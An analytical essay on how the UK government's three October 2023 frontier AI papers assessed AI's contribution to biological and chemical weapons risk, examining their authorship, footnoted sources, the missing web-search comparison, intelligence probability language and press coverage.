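# Biological and chemical weapons in the UK government's October 2023 papers on frontier AI

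## The three papers and how they were produced

Frontier AI is the UK government's term for general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. In late 2023 these were chiefly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, which are trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions and follow instructions in ordinary language. A model that can help a student plan a laboratory experiment might also help someone who means harm. In October 2023 the government published three papers that discussed this possibility, among many others. They appeared a week before the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

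The main paper is the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Annex A, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), is a foresight paper by the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) on how the technology might develop up to 2030. Annex B, *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025*, is a short security assessment in the style of an intelligence report. The government's website gives the publication date as 25 October, but the press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), gives it as Thursday 26 October, the day Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, spoke about AI at the Royal Society. An overnight embargo probably explains the difference.

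According to the UK government's publication page, *Frontier AI* (2023), officials wrote the discussion paper to inform the talks at the summit, and it does not represent government policy. The foresight annex opens with a similar disclaimer, but the security assessment has none. The press release listed the design of bioweapons by non-state actors, along with cyber-attacks, among the misuse risks the summit would focus on. The first roundtable on 1 November covered misuse, including biosecurity, according to the chairs' summaries published as the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

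In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) presented the papers as "our analysis", pointed out that they included an assessment by the intelligence communities, and called them a "stark warning". His description is compatible with the disclaimers, since an analysis need not be a policy, but it encourages more trust in the papers than the disclaimers do.

### Authors, reviewers and sources

None of the three papers has a byline. The acknowledgements and the notes on method are the only guide to who shaped them.

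The discussion paper is subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk". In the introduction, the department explained that it had concentrated on evidence for risks, and acknowledged that some experts think some of those risks are overstated. Such a paper is likely to collect worrying findings more diligently than reassuring ones. However, readers can look up the studies it cites through its 279 numbered notes, sixteen of which are in the page or so on biology and chemistry.

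Eight outside experts reviewed a draft. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, is one of the founders of deep learning, the method behind today's models. Sara Hooker ran a machine-learning research laboratory at the company Cohere. Arvind Narayanan is a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about inflated claims for AI. William Isaac worked on the ethics of AI at Google DeepMind, Paul Christiano on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), and Irene Solaiman on policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Alexander Babuta directed a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, and John McDermid was a professor of safety at the University of York. The panel was well qualified to judge what a language model can do or how well a safeguard will work, but none of the eight was a specialist in biological or chemical weapons. The department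 stated that the reviewers "only provided comments for consideration" and that the paper does not represent their views.

GO-Science consulted more widely, combining desk research between April and September 2023 with advice from more than 50 experts. It thanked them for helping "often with unreasonable deadlines". Over 30 experts from industry and academia also contributed to the annex's five scenarios for 2030, which GO-Science built by combining workshop discussion with a systematic check of which combinations of uncertain factors were plausible. Like the discussion paper, the annex has notes and references. GO-Science warned that many of these cite preprints, which journals had not yet reviewed.

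The acknowledgements of the foresight annex give the names and posts of fifty people. Most work in computer science, robotics, economics, law or technology policy. Seven were at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis. McDermid is also listed. Nobody on the list has a post in biological or chemical weapons. The closest are a senior lecturer in bioengineering at Imperial College, two clinical researchers from Birmingham, two members of a Cambridge centre that studies catastrophic risks of many kinds, and the government's Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security. But GO-Science also thanked unnamed officials from the Ministry of Defence, the Home Office, the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ and other bodies, any of whom could have known the subject well.

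Specialists in biosecurity and bioscience research were available to interview. In the week of the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, released its own report on AI and the life sciences. It had interviewed more than 30 experts for the report, including such specialists, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI could be used to develop bioweapons if not regulated urgently*.

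The security assessment is the hardest of the three to judge from outside. It runs to six pages, names no contributor and cites no study. It describes its sources in one sentence, as existing and new research, intelligence assessments, expert insights and open-source material. This is normal for the genre, in which readers are expected to rely on the institution and a fixed vocabulary of probability instead of footnotes. But that sentence applies to the whole document, which is mostly about other subjects, such as fraud, hacking and disinformation. A reader can't tell from the text whether intelligence informed the few lines on weapons or whether they rest entirely on published work.

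### What the papers covered

All three papers define frontier AI as general-purpose. Taken literally, that definition excludes the software most obviously relevant to biology. The department said the discussion paper would not cover powerful "narrow" systems, which do one task or a few, and gave AlphaFold as an example. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It is one of what the department called biological design tools, which are models that learn from biological data and help to design proteins or other biological agents.

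The diagram of the summit's scope in the same introduction includes narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, with models for bioengineering as the example, so the summit had a wider remit than the paper meant to inform it. Despite the exclusion, the passage on weapons also returns to AlphaFold, on the grounds that a general-purpose model can operate a specialised one and make it easier to use. In practice, the exclusion limited the discussion of design tools to a paragraph.

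The security assessment covered generative AI, which it defined as systems that can create new content. It dealt mainly with text and images, though a model that generates new proteins would also meet the definition. It looked no further ahead than 2025 and excluded military uses, and its passages on weapons concerned violent non-state actors. GO-Science looked as far as 2030 but said little about present-day risks, which it thought other publications had covered well. None of the papers examined whether AI might help a state with an existing weapons programme, for which money, staff and equipment would be much smaller obstacles.

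### From intention to a weapon

The discussion paper deals with biological and chemical weapons under the heading of dual-use science. Research or technology is dual-use when the same knowledge can be used for both good and harm, as is true of much of biology and chemistry. For example, people need to understand how a disease spreads to stop it, but that knowledge could also help someone spread it. A developer therefore cannot remove the dangerous subjects from a model without making it less useful to doctors and researchers.

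Learning what weapon to make and how to make it is only the first step. A person then needs materials and equipment, some of which suppliers and governments control. They must produce the agent in a form and quantity that works, and deliver it to its target. Failure at any stage is enough to stop the attempt.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why this matters for claims about AI. Suppose someone has a one in two chance of acquiring the knowledge and a one in ten chance of getting through each of the other three stages. If the stages are independent, the overall chance is one in 2,000. A perfect tutor who made the knowledge certain would double that to one in 1,000, which is still small. But the stages are not really independent. Good advice might also help a person find a supplier or work out why a production step keeps failing, and the effect would then be larger than in this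 calculation. Much of the argument over AI and weapons depends on how much AI advice helps with the later, physical stages.

The main reason to doubt that a model's help would go far is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A bread recipe cannot convey how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough, and laboratory work is full of similar judgements. Someone without this skill may follow correct instructions, fail, and not be able to see why. A model that learned from text might teach such skills poorly because nobody wrote them down, but its answers to a beginner's questions might replace some of the time at the bench, and only a test can show whether they do.

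Such a test has to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than with other available tools, such as web search. If a chatbot correctly answers a question about a toxin, that shows the model has the information, but it doesn't show uplift if a search engine would have turned up the same thing in a minute. To measure uplift, researchers need a control group of people who attempt the same task without the AI. The published studies had no such comparison when the UK papers came out, as the department conceded in the discussion paper.

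### The later web versions

The papers now exist as PDFs dated October 2023 and as web pages. The web editions of the discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, and the security assessment, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, both give 28 April 2025 as their update date, but their passages on biology and chemistry match the PDFs word for word. Elsewhere the differences are small. The web editions use numerals in place of some number words, reorder the discussion paper's title, and add written descriptions of the figures for people who use screen readers. The description of the scope diagram spells out the reference to bioengineering models.

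The only change logged for that date is the addition of a third annex, GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report (Annex C)*, which gives a fuller version of the scenarios in the foresight annex. In it, GO-Science acknowledged that experts had developed and reviewed the scenarios "swiftly" to be ready for the summit, and that some evidence or perspectives may have been missing as a result.

### Press coverage in October 2023

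Most journalists encountered the papers through Sunak's speech, in which weapons were the first danger he named: "AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons." The *Daily Express* based its headline on that line, but changed "easier to build" to "used to build" (Spyro, 2023, *Get AI wrong and it could be used to build chemical weapons*). The *Independent* article *Human extinction risk from AI on same scale as pandemics* (2023) led on extinction and quoted the weapons line lower down. Sunak had also said that he did not want to be alarmist, and that people need not lose sleep over the risk of humanity losing control of AI.

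Outlets that worked from the documents mostly used the security assessment. The BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns*, published before Sunak had spoken, opened with cyber-attacks. Its second paragraph mentioned that AI could help terrorists plan biological or chemical attacks, and its third added that some experts doubted the forecasts. That order was fair, since the assessment also puts digital risks first. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* covered it in much the same way, and Army Technology quoted the assessment's sentence on chemical, biological and radiological weapons. TechRound mentioned the obstacles an attacker would still face but reported that AI was already lowering them, whereas the assessment states only that AI could speed up a decline already under way.

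Gizmodo's article *Evil-Doers Could Use AI to Create Deadly Biological or Chemical Weapons* quoted two of the more alarming sentences from the discussion paper. It left out the accompanying reservations, including the department's view that the effect of current systems was still limited.

Several reporters also did not clearly distinguish the papers. Stickings (2023), in *The National* article *Rishi Sunak seeks 'peace of mind' about AI dangers*, described all three as backed by intelligence assessments and attributed intelligence sources to the GO-Science paper in particular, although GO-Science had described its method as expert consultation and desk research. The error is understandable, because the government's own press release treated the three as parts of one report and mentioned intelligence in its opening lines. But it lent the authority of the intelligence agencies to the whole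 set, when only the security assessment lists intelligence among its sources.

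## What the discussion paper claimed

The discussion paper covers weapons in nineteen sentences under the heading "Dual Use Science risks". After a short opening, the section has three parts, on current capabilities, projected capabilities, and potential risks and impacts. Most of the sentences are observations about what AI can already do or forecasts of what it might do later, and two are admissions of ignorance. The headings don't always match the content, since the most important admission about present-day evidence comes under "Projected capabilities".

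The department opened by predicting that frontier AI could speed up the life sciences, with "tremendous beneficial applications", and warning that people might also use it to develop biological or chemical weapons. It gave no source for either forecast. It then conceded that experts disagree about how much risk AI will pose for biosecurity, citing a forthcoming report from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* by Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023). Carter and colleagues did find disagreement about the level of risk and about which tools posed the most, but the department left out their finding that experts broadly agreed the technology was likely to pose some risk.

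### Current capabilities

The nine sentences on current capabilities are observations, except for a forecast at the end of the last one. The department first wrote that models can give "user-tailored scientific knowledge" and laboratory instructions, which someone could exploit. Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can tailor its answers, because a user can describe a problem and ask follow-up questions. But the department did not specify who the user was. Carter and colleagues distinguished novices, who may not notice when a model is wrong, from people trained in a neighbouring field, who may already have laboratory skills and can more easily spot a bad answer. They thought the trained group could find the information without a model, though a model might make the search easier. The department's sentence applies to both groups, although the risks are quite different.

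The next claim is that "studies have shown that systems may provide instruction" on acquiring biological and chemical materials. The note cites only one study, a preprint by Soice and colleagues (2023) titled *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-use Biotechnology?*, and the title does not suggest that it covers chemical materials. A study can show that a model gave such instructions, or how often it did so, but "have shown that systems may" leaves it unclear what was found.

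The department said that models also have "some ability" to design experiments and to work out why they fail. It again cited Carter and colleagues, who reported that many of the experts they interviewed had pointed to this ability. The interviews are useful evidence, but they did not measure the ability. The report also said that the help was likely to be limited to tasks that others had already described publicly, and that users would still need practical skill to check whether an experiment had worked. The department added that web search and specialised software can make a model better at such tasks, and cited a preprint by Bran and colleagues (2023) on ChemCrow, a system that connects a language model to chemistry software.

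A model can also give orders to laboratory robots, or to "cloud labs", automated laboratories that customers operate remotely. The department cited a preprint for this claim, Boiko and colleagues (2023), *Emergent Autonomous Scientific Research Capabilities of Large Language Models*. Two earlier notes in the discussion paper list the same preprint under "Gomes et al.", so a reader could mistake it for two studies. The department's description of the preprint, in an earlier chapter, is about making chemicals. Biology is harder to automate. Carter and colleagues noted that scientists had fully automated some chemistry research but only parts of the process for living systems. That distinction would have been useful in a passage about both kinds of weapon.

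The remaining observations concern biological design tools. The department wrote that people can combine general-purpose models with narrower tools, citing a preprint by Sandbrink (2023) on how their risks differ. Its examples of narrower tools were AlphaFold 2 (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) and RFdiffusion (Watson and colleagues, 2023), which designs new proteins. AlphaFold 2 isn't a design tool under the stricter definition in the NTI report, because it doesn't propose new proteins.

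The department then claimed that narrow tools can "already" generate new proteins with "single simple functions", and can support the engineering of biological agents with several desired properties at once. Besides the RFdiffusion paper and the NTI report, it cited a study by Ogden and colleagues (2019) of the protein shell of a virus. The claim about simple proteins is well supported. In the NTI report, Carter and colleagues were much more guarded about combinations of properties. They explained that errors compound, so every extra property makes a design less likely to work. Even for single proteins, experts reported success rates of 20 to 50 percent on the most successful tasks. The report described significant uncertainty about whether or when such tools could reliably design anything as complex as a pathogen. The department's sentence is still true because "support" is a loose verb,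 but it could easily lead a reader to overestimate the tools.

Developers often release design tools as open source, and the department pointed out that this makes safeguards difficult. The three works it cited are examples of tools: RFdiffusion, a protein model called Ankh (Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) and another by Madani and colleagues (2023). Examples can't establish that safeguards are difficult, but the department's argument is good, because a developer who has given the software away can't refuse a particular user or take it back.

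Finally, the discussion paper claimed that frontier AI can instruct specialised systems and make them easier to use. If true, this matters a great deal, because the difficulty of using design tools helps restrict them to specialists. Some require detailed knowledge of protein structure just to enter a request. A chatbot that turned a plain request into the right inputs would remove part of that obstacle. However, the department's source is ChemCrow again, so the evidence comes from chemistry. For biology, Carter and colleagues mostly described combining the two kinds of system as something experts expected soon. The department also cited ChemCrow for the forecast that general-purpose models may one day have similar abilities of their own. That is a strange choice, since ChemCrow gets its abilities from outside tools.

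### The missing comparison with web search

Under "Projected capabilities" the department forecast that future models will "likely" know more, reason better and make more complex plans. It gave no source there, but in an earlier chapter of the discussion paper it argued at length that trends in computing power, data and algorithms mean progress will continue.

The discussion paper added that "some expect" experimental instructions to become more accessible, partly because models will generate images and video, and science to become more automated. Its note cites the NTI report, which does not match this exactly. In their discussion of language models, Carter and colleagues described models that take in images or recordings of laboratory work and give feedback on it. The department may have been working from a draft with different wording. The difference matters for tacit knowledge because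 demonstration videos are already online, but a model that watches a beginner's attempt and corrects it would be new.

The department then acknowledged that "it remains unclear whether frontier AI systems add additional capability" over existing tools such as web search, because "studies do not yet control for this". In other words, nobody had measured uplift, which is the share of people who complete a task with a model's help minus the share who complete it with web search alone. A study without a control group measures only the first share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of people succeed with the model. If 5 percent succeed with web search alone, the model made a large difference. If 28 percent do, it made hardly any, and if 35 percent do, it reduced its users' chances, which is possible when it gives wrong answers with confidence. Most of the works the department cited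 did not measure even the first share, because they examined what a model or tool could produce rather than what people then managed to do with it.

This most weakens the claims about tailored knowledge, acquiring materials and troubleshooting, since a determined person might find the same information online. Some of the experts Carter and colleagues interviewed thought that a chatbot gathers information faster but adds very little to what internet searches have long made possible. A search engine can't operate robots or design tools, so the useful test for those claims is whether people do better with a chatbot than with the robot's ordinary software or the design tool's own instructions. The department did not raise that question.

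None of this shows that uplift was zero. Several of the interviewed experts believed that a model could quickly bring a beginner to an undergraduate's, or even a doctoral student's, understanding of a topic. Speed might matter too, if it kept someone from giving up. But academics who had tried the models found them imprecise on technical questions. The studies available in October 2023 could not settle the matter, and the department was right to admit it. Because the admission is about current evidence, it should have come before the nine sentences on current capabilities. Instead it follows them, without a footnote, at the end of a paragraph about the future.

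### Potential risks and impacts

The department's overall judgement was that the impact of current systems on biological and chemical security risks "is still limited", but it gave no source or reason. In the next section, it wrote that current models provide limited uplift for cyber-attacks because "they often hallucinate or otherwise give unhelpful answers". (To hallucinate is to present false information as fact.) Carter and colleagues pointed out that the same weakness would hamper a novice in a laboratory, but the department did not mention it in the passage on weapons.

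The omission matters because how long the reassurance will last depends on the reason for it. If the main limit is that models make mistakes, better models will remove it, but if people fail mainly because they lack materials and hands-on skill, better models might change much less.

In the same sentence, the department also forecast that near-future capabilities "have the potential to increase dual-use science capabilities". This is close to circular, since it amounts to predicting that better capabilities will mean better capabilities, and it gives no date. Dual-use capabilities include beneficial ones, so strictly speaking the department did not predict a rise in risk, although it clearly meant to.

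The discussion paper also warned that current systems pose risks particularly where supply chains for biological and chemical materials "already feature vulnerabilities". The reasoning is sound, because advice on how to buy a material is of little use if nobody will sell it. But the department gave no source or example. The NTI report by Carter and colleagues described a likely example: many companies that make DNA to order checked their customers and the sequences they requested, but these checks were largely voluntary. If AI advice does most damage where there are weaknesses like this, a government could reduce the danger by regulating suppliers, whatever happens to the models. The department did not draw that conclusion, but the NTI report recommended making such checks a legal requirement.

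"Significant barriers remain for novel laboratory work" is the last reservation, and the only one in this part with a footnote. In the source, Carter and colleagues listed funding, infrastructure, access to materials and tacit knowledge as barriers that a malicious user of a language model would still face, but did not restrict the list to novel work. The word "novel" could suggest that well-documented work presents no serious difficulty, though the department may have meant work that is new to the person doing it. The source also covers only biology, and the passage cites nothing on the barriers to making a chemical weapon.

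The department ended by forecasting, again without a source, that advances in AI and laboratory automation could reduce some of these barriers. The NTI report only weakly supports the part about automation. Few of its experts were worried about malicious use of automated science, and it was unclear whether or when AI could fully automate work in biology.

### What the footnotes support

Notes 193 to 208 belong to this passage. Note 198 only defines cloud labs. The other fifteen contain nineteen citations of ten different works. The links in the PDF of the UK government's paper show which of these works had appeared in journals and which were still preprints.

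| Work | Status in October 2023 | Notes | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and colleagues (NTI report) | Forthcoming | 193, 194, 196, 203, 207, 208 | 6 |
| Bran and colleagues (ChemCrow) | Preprint | 197, 205, 206 | 3 |
| Soice and colleagues | Preprint | 195 | 1 |
| Boiko and colleagues | Preprint | 199 | 1 |
| Sandbrink | Preprint | 200 | 1 |
| Ahmed and colleagues (Ankh) | Preprint | 204 | 1 |
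| Watson and colleagues (RFdiffusion) | Journal article | 202, 203, 204 | 3 |
| Jumper and colleagues (AlphaFold 2) | Journal article | 201 | 1 |
| Ogden and colleagues | Journal article | 203 | 1 |
| Madani and colleagues | Journal article | 204 | 1 |

Six of the citations are to the forthcoming report, seven are to preprints and six are to peer-reviewed journal articles. The four articles cited are all about proteins and the tools for designing them, which are the narrow systems that the department had said it would not cover. Every footnoted claim about the abilities of frontier AI itself, from tailored advice to the control of robots, relies only on a preprint or the NTI report.

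Citing preprints was acceptable on a subject this new, since ChatGPT was less than a year old and journals publish slowly. But the discussion paper should have told readers that all the peer-reviewed evidence was on one side of the subject. It lacks even the general warning about preprints that GO-Science put in its annex.

The NTI report is a bigger problem because readers could not consult it when the discussion paper was published. The notes give only its title, the name of the organisation and the word "forthcoming", with no authors, page numbers or link. NTI released the report on 30 October, five days after the date on the discussion paper. According to NTI's press release, *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*, the launch took place in London, on the margins of the summit. Delegates therefore had about two days to compare the two documents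 before the talks began, and journalists who covered the discussion paper on 26 October could not compare them.

Once published, the report supported most of what the department had drawn from it, apart from the mismatches described above. Its evidence is expert opinion rather than measurement. Carter and colleagues based it on structured interviews and an online workshop in August 2023, and did not try to bring the experts to a consensus. The department cited this report more than any other work on the list, but it is not independent of the other nine, because it draws on at least four of them. It discusses ChemCrow, AlphaFold 2 and RFdiffusion, and adapts a diagram from Sandbrink's preprint.

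All nine sentences on current capabilities have at least one note, but of the four on potential risks and impacts, only the sentence about remaining barriers has any. The department documented what the technology could do quite thoroughly, but gave readers almost no sources for checking how dangerous that made it. Sources are missing both for the warning about supply chains and for the two reservations that most soften the alarm, the phrase "still limited" and the reservation about web search.

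### The path of "almost certainly"

In the introduction to the chapter on misuse, just before the passage, the department wrote that frontier AI may help bad actors carry out cyber-attacks, run disinformation campaigns and design biological or chemical weapons. The next sentence, the most confident near the passage, states that frontier AI "will almost certainly continue to lower the barriers" facing less skilled actors. Note 192 cites Annex B, the security assessment, without a page or paragraph number.

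The original is in paragraph 5 of the UK government's security assessment, and the department made two changes to it. One was to replace "Generative AI" with "Frontier AI" in the discussion paper. Generative AI is a different category that includes cheap and freely available programs, such as those that clone voices or make fake images, and paragraph 5 begins with the growing availability and accessibility of such tools. The change turned a judgement about the spread of ordinary tools into one about the most advanced systems.

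The department also cut the end of the sentence, which describes the actors as "seeking to conduct previously unattainable attacks". The cut makes the claim vaguer but not more alarming. The department could have used the most frightening version, in the assessment's summary, which says that these technologies almost certainly *enable* such attacks.

The bigger change is in the sentence's context. In the assessment, the sentence introduces threats of every kind, and the next paragraph covers criminals' use of AI for fraud, ransomware and voice cloning. In the discussion paper, it directly follows a list that ends with weapons, and a few lines later comes the first section after the list, "Dual Use Science risks", which is about weapons. A hurried reader could apply "almost certainly" to biological weapons in particular, but neither paper supports that reading.

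The security assessment defines "almost certainly" on a scale that ties such phrases to percentages. The discussion paper has no scale. It also omits a judgement that the assessment makes with the same confidence, two paragraphs after the first and much closer to the subject of weapons, that dependence on physical supply chains "will almost certainly remain an impediment" to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks.

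## What the security assessment claimed, and with what confidence

The UK government's security assessment ends with a diagram of the probability yardstick, a scale of seven terms that British intelligence analysts use with fixed meanings. "Almost certainly", for example, means a chance of about 95 percent or more. Most of the assessment's claims about weapons use none of the seven terms, and the firmest claim that does use one is reassuring.

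### The probability yardstick

Scales of this kind exist because people interpret ordinary words for probability differently. Sherman Kent, a senior American analyst, gave the classic example in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office warned of a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. When a State Department official asked what odds that meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the official had assumed.

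The British yardstick is based on a scale that Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence, says it developed in the early 2000s (Defence Intelligence, 2023). Analysts across government now use an updated version. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a team that sets standards for these analysts, explained the choice of words over numbers in its *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023). Most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55 percent would look too precise.

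| Term | Range | Gap before the next term |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 5–10% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 20–25% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 35–40% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 50–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 75–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 90–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | none |

The six gaps, which add up to 30 of the 100 percentage points, are deliberate. Defence Intelligence explained that a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy, presumably because it would imply that an analyst can tell a 20 percent chance from a 21 percent one. PHIA also marks the edges of most bands as approximate, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 78 percent can reasonably choose the nearest term. The middle gap is the awkward one, because "realistic possibility" stops just short of 50 percent and "likely" starts at about 55, which leaves no term for an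 even chance.

PHIA chose terms that match how an average reader understands them, but individual readers can differ widely. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports the results of an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people put numbers on such phrases. "Realistic possibility" produced the widest spread of answers. The participants were volunteers, so they may not be typical of the public, let alone officials. Still, a reader who hasn't seen the yardstick is unlikely to guess that "realistic possibility", the phrase the assessment uses about biotechnology, means 40 to 50 percent.

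### Probability and confidence in the evidence

A probability can rest on strong or weak evidence, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone. Someone who tosses a fair coin can put the chance of heads at 50 percent and be very sure of that figure. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give each a 50 percent chance of winning, but would change the figure on hearing that one had lost its goalkeeper.

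UK intelligence practice treats likelihood and confidence separately. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines analytical confidence as "the soundness and stability of the foundations" under a judgement of likelihood. Analysts rate it high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then explain in a short statement where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

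That guidance was published after the security assessment, but the separation was already in place. The Ministry of Defence's intelligence doctrine, *JDP 2-00 (4th Edition)* (2023), published two months before the assessment, specified that the yardstick was for probability only. In its April 2023 standards, PHIA also told analysts to use a "robust" method to make the quality of their information explicit.

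The security assessment gives no confidence rating for any of its judgements, so a reader who sees "almost certainly" can't tell whether that probability rests on years of reporting on how terrorists buy equipment or on common sense. The omission may not have broken any rule. The Ministry of Defence made the yardstick compulsory for its own analysts but let organisations choose which of their products should carry confidence ratings, and the government has not said which body drafted the assessment.

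A confidence rating would not have solved everything. A research brief from the US National Intelligence University pointed out that the line between the two measures is unclear, because the same factors matter equally for both. It also noted that American agencies define confidence levels differently, which confuses analysts and readers. The statement accompanying a rating might have been more useful than the rating itself. The assessment's first paragraph comes close to providing part of such a statement. It calls the implications of generative AI "challenging to assess" because of the pace of progress, the breadth of the technology and the lack of agreement on how to measure models. By PHIA's criteria, those are reasons for lower confidence. In response, the assessment looked no further ahead than 2025, which helps, but it did not tell readers which of the remaining judgements deserved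 less confidence.

### The passages on weapons

Three passages relate to biological and chemical weapons: paragraph 7, on terrorists; an entry called "Weapon instruction" in paragraph 10; and a few lines on biotechnology in the conclusions. Together they contain seven relevant claims.

| Passage | Claim | Wording | Yardstick range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 7 | AI will improve terrorists' ability to develop weapons | "has the potential to" | None |
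| Paragraph 7 | Physical supply chains will still impede sophisticated physical attacks | "almost certainly" | 95–100% |
| Paragraph 10 | Violent non-state actors can use AI to assemble knowledge | "can" | None |
| Paragraph 10 | Other barriers will persist | "will" | None |
| Paragraph 10 | AI will speed up the fall in those barriers | "could" | None |
| Conclusions | AI will accelerate some related technologies, such as biotechnology | "realistic possibility" | 40–50% |
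| Conclusions | Any resulting rise in risk will come after 2025 | "likely" | 55–75% |

Paragraph 7 begins by listing six areas in which generative AI might help terrorists. Weapons development comes fifth, after propaganda, radicalisation, recruitment and funding. The paragraph does not specify the kind of weapon, and its phrase "has the potential to" is not on the probability yardstick. The previous paragraph does estimate the likelihood of misuse by ordinary criminals, using "highly likely" both for their adoption of the technology and for its effect on fraud, ransomware and other crimes.

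The evidence on terrorists was probably thinner. In *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, a report from the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) found early experiments by terrorists with generative AI but little sign of widespread adoption. Their examples were all propaganda, such as posters and racist images.

The second sentence of paragraph 7 contains the firmest judgement related to biological and chemical weapons, that dependence on physical supply chains will "almost certainly" remain an impediment to sophisticated physical attacks. The judgement is sensible but modest, because the drafters were at least 95 percent sure only that the impediment would remain, not that an attack would fail. They did not indicate how much it would slow an attacker down or define "sophisticated", though biological and chemical weapons presumably qualify.

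The three-sentence entry on "Weapon instruction" is the assessment's most direct statement on the subject. According to its first sentence, generative AI "can be used to assemble knowledge on physical attacks", including attacks with chemical, biological and radiological weapons. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) This is a claim about what is possible, and people can use a library for the same purpose. The entry does not compare AI with web search, so it has the same gap that the department admitted to in the discussion paper. Assembling knowledge is also a weaker claim than the "instruction" in the heading. Sunak's claim that AI could make such weapons "easier to build" is stronger than either.

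In the second sentence, the drafters wrote that the leading companies were building safeguards, with varying effectiveness. In the third, they wrote that other barriers, including tacit knowledge and the difficulty of acquiring components, "will persist", but that these barriers "have been falling" and generative AI "could accelerate this trend". They could have supported the claim about past decline with an example or a source, but they gave neither, and they did not explain how AI could speed up the decline.

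The yardstick is meant to discourage wording such as "could accelerate". In its 2023 framework, PHIA warned against terms that imply a judgement without stating it clearly, and gave the example "if x were to occur, then y might happen". PHIA also asked for judgements that events could prove wrong, each with a hypothesis, a probability term and a timeframe. The claim about barriers has a timeframe, since paragraph 10 lists risks that "could manifest by 2025", but it has no probability term. It is also hard to think of an event that would refute it, because the claim that AI could lower the barriers would have remained true even if they had stopped falling the next day.

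Five of the six entries in paragraph 10 have no yardstick term. The exception is the entry on cyber-attacks, which describes it as "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. The omission is defensible, because the paragraph lists things that might go wrong, and an analyst with no basis for a percentage does better to write "could" than to pick a band at random. But an analyst might also write "could" about a danger that is improbable and still worth mentioning. Readers need to know which meaning was intended, and they can't tell from the entry on biological and chemical weapons.

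The BBC changed the wording of two of the assessment's claims. It turned "can be used" into a warning about what AI "could" do by 2025, a small change that made a claim about the present into one about the future. It also reported that AI was "likely" to help create faster and larger cyber-attacks, where the assessment used only "can". On the yardstick, "likely" means a probability of 55 to 75 percent, so a reader who looked it up would find odds that the assessment had not given.

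The third passage is the only one in which the drafters used yardstick terms about biology. They saw a "realistic possibility" (40 to 50 percent) that by 2025 generative AI would accelerate some of the technologies it converges with, including quantum computing, novel materials, telecommunications and biotechnology. Because the judgement covers only "some of" these technologies, faster progress in telecommunications alone would make it correct. Faster progress in biotechnology would not necessarily mean greater danger, because most biotechnology goes into things like medicines and crops. The drafters treated the danger separately, and judged that any increase in risk would "likely" be felt beyond 2025. They did not mention weapons in this passage.

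### Where weapons came in the ranking

The security assessment divided the risks into digital, political and physical groups, which overlapped. It rated digital risks, such as cybercrime and hacking, as the most likely and as having the highest impact to 2025. It expected political risks, such as the manipulation of voters, to match digital risks in significance as adoption widened, and said that physical risks would "likely rise".

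The assessment did not say which group of risks "Weapon instruction" belonged to, so the 55 to 75 percent chance it gave of a rise in physical risks can't be taken as the chance of a rise in the danger from weapons. The reason it gave for the rise was that organisations would build generative AI into physical systems, including critical infrastructure, where it might fail or be open to attack. That concern is about power stations and buildings, and has no obvious connection with a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon.

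Paragraph 10 covers only "the most significant risks", and "weapon instruction" is the last of its six entries. The assessment does not present the list as a ranking, but it starts with the digital risks, which the assessment had already put first, followed by the political ones.

The drafters probably ranked digital risks highest for impact because they were considering the harm they actually expected in the period. A successful biological attack could kill a great many people, but a disaster that almost certainly won't happen adds little to expected harm. If that was their reasoning, the ranking implies that they thought a major AI-assisted biological or chemical attack improbable before 2025. This is an inference, however, and someone who cared mainly about the worst case would see the ranking differently.

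The ranking also covers a short period, "the next 18 months", which from October 2023 runs to about April 2025. Elsewhere the assessment uses "to 2025" and "by 2025" without specifying whether it means the start or the end of the year.

The exclusion of military risks narrows the reassurance as well, because the "almost certainly" of paragraph 7 does not extend to governments.

### From a lower barrier to the chance of an attack

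The security assessment uses "almost certainly" for two judgements. The first is that generative AI will continue to lower barriers for less sophisticated actors, a judgement the department reused in the discussion paper. The second is that supply chains will remain an impediment. Both can be true, though they seem to conflict, because help with one step of an attack may leave the others as hard as before.

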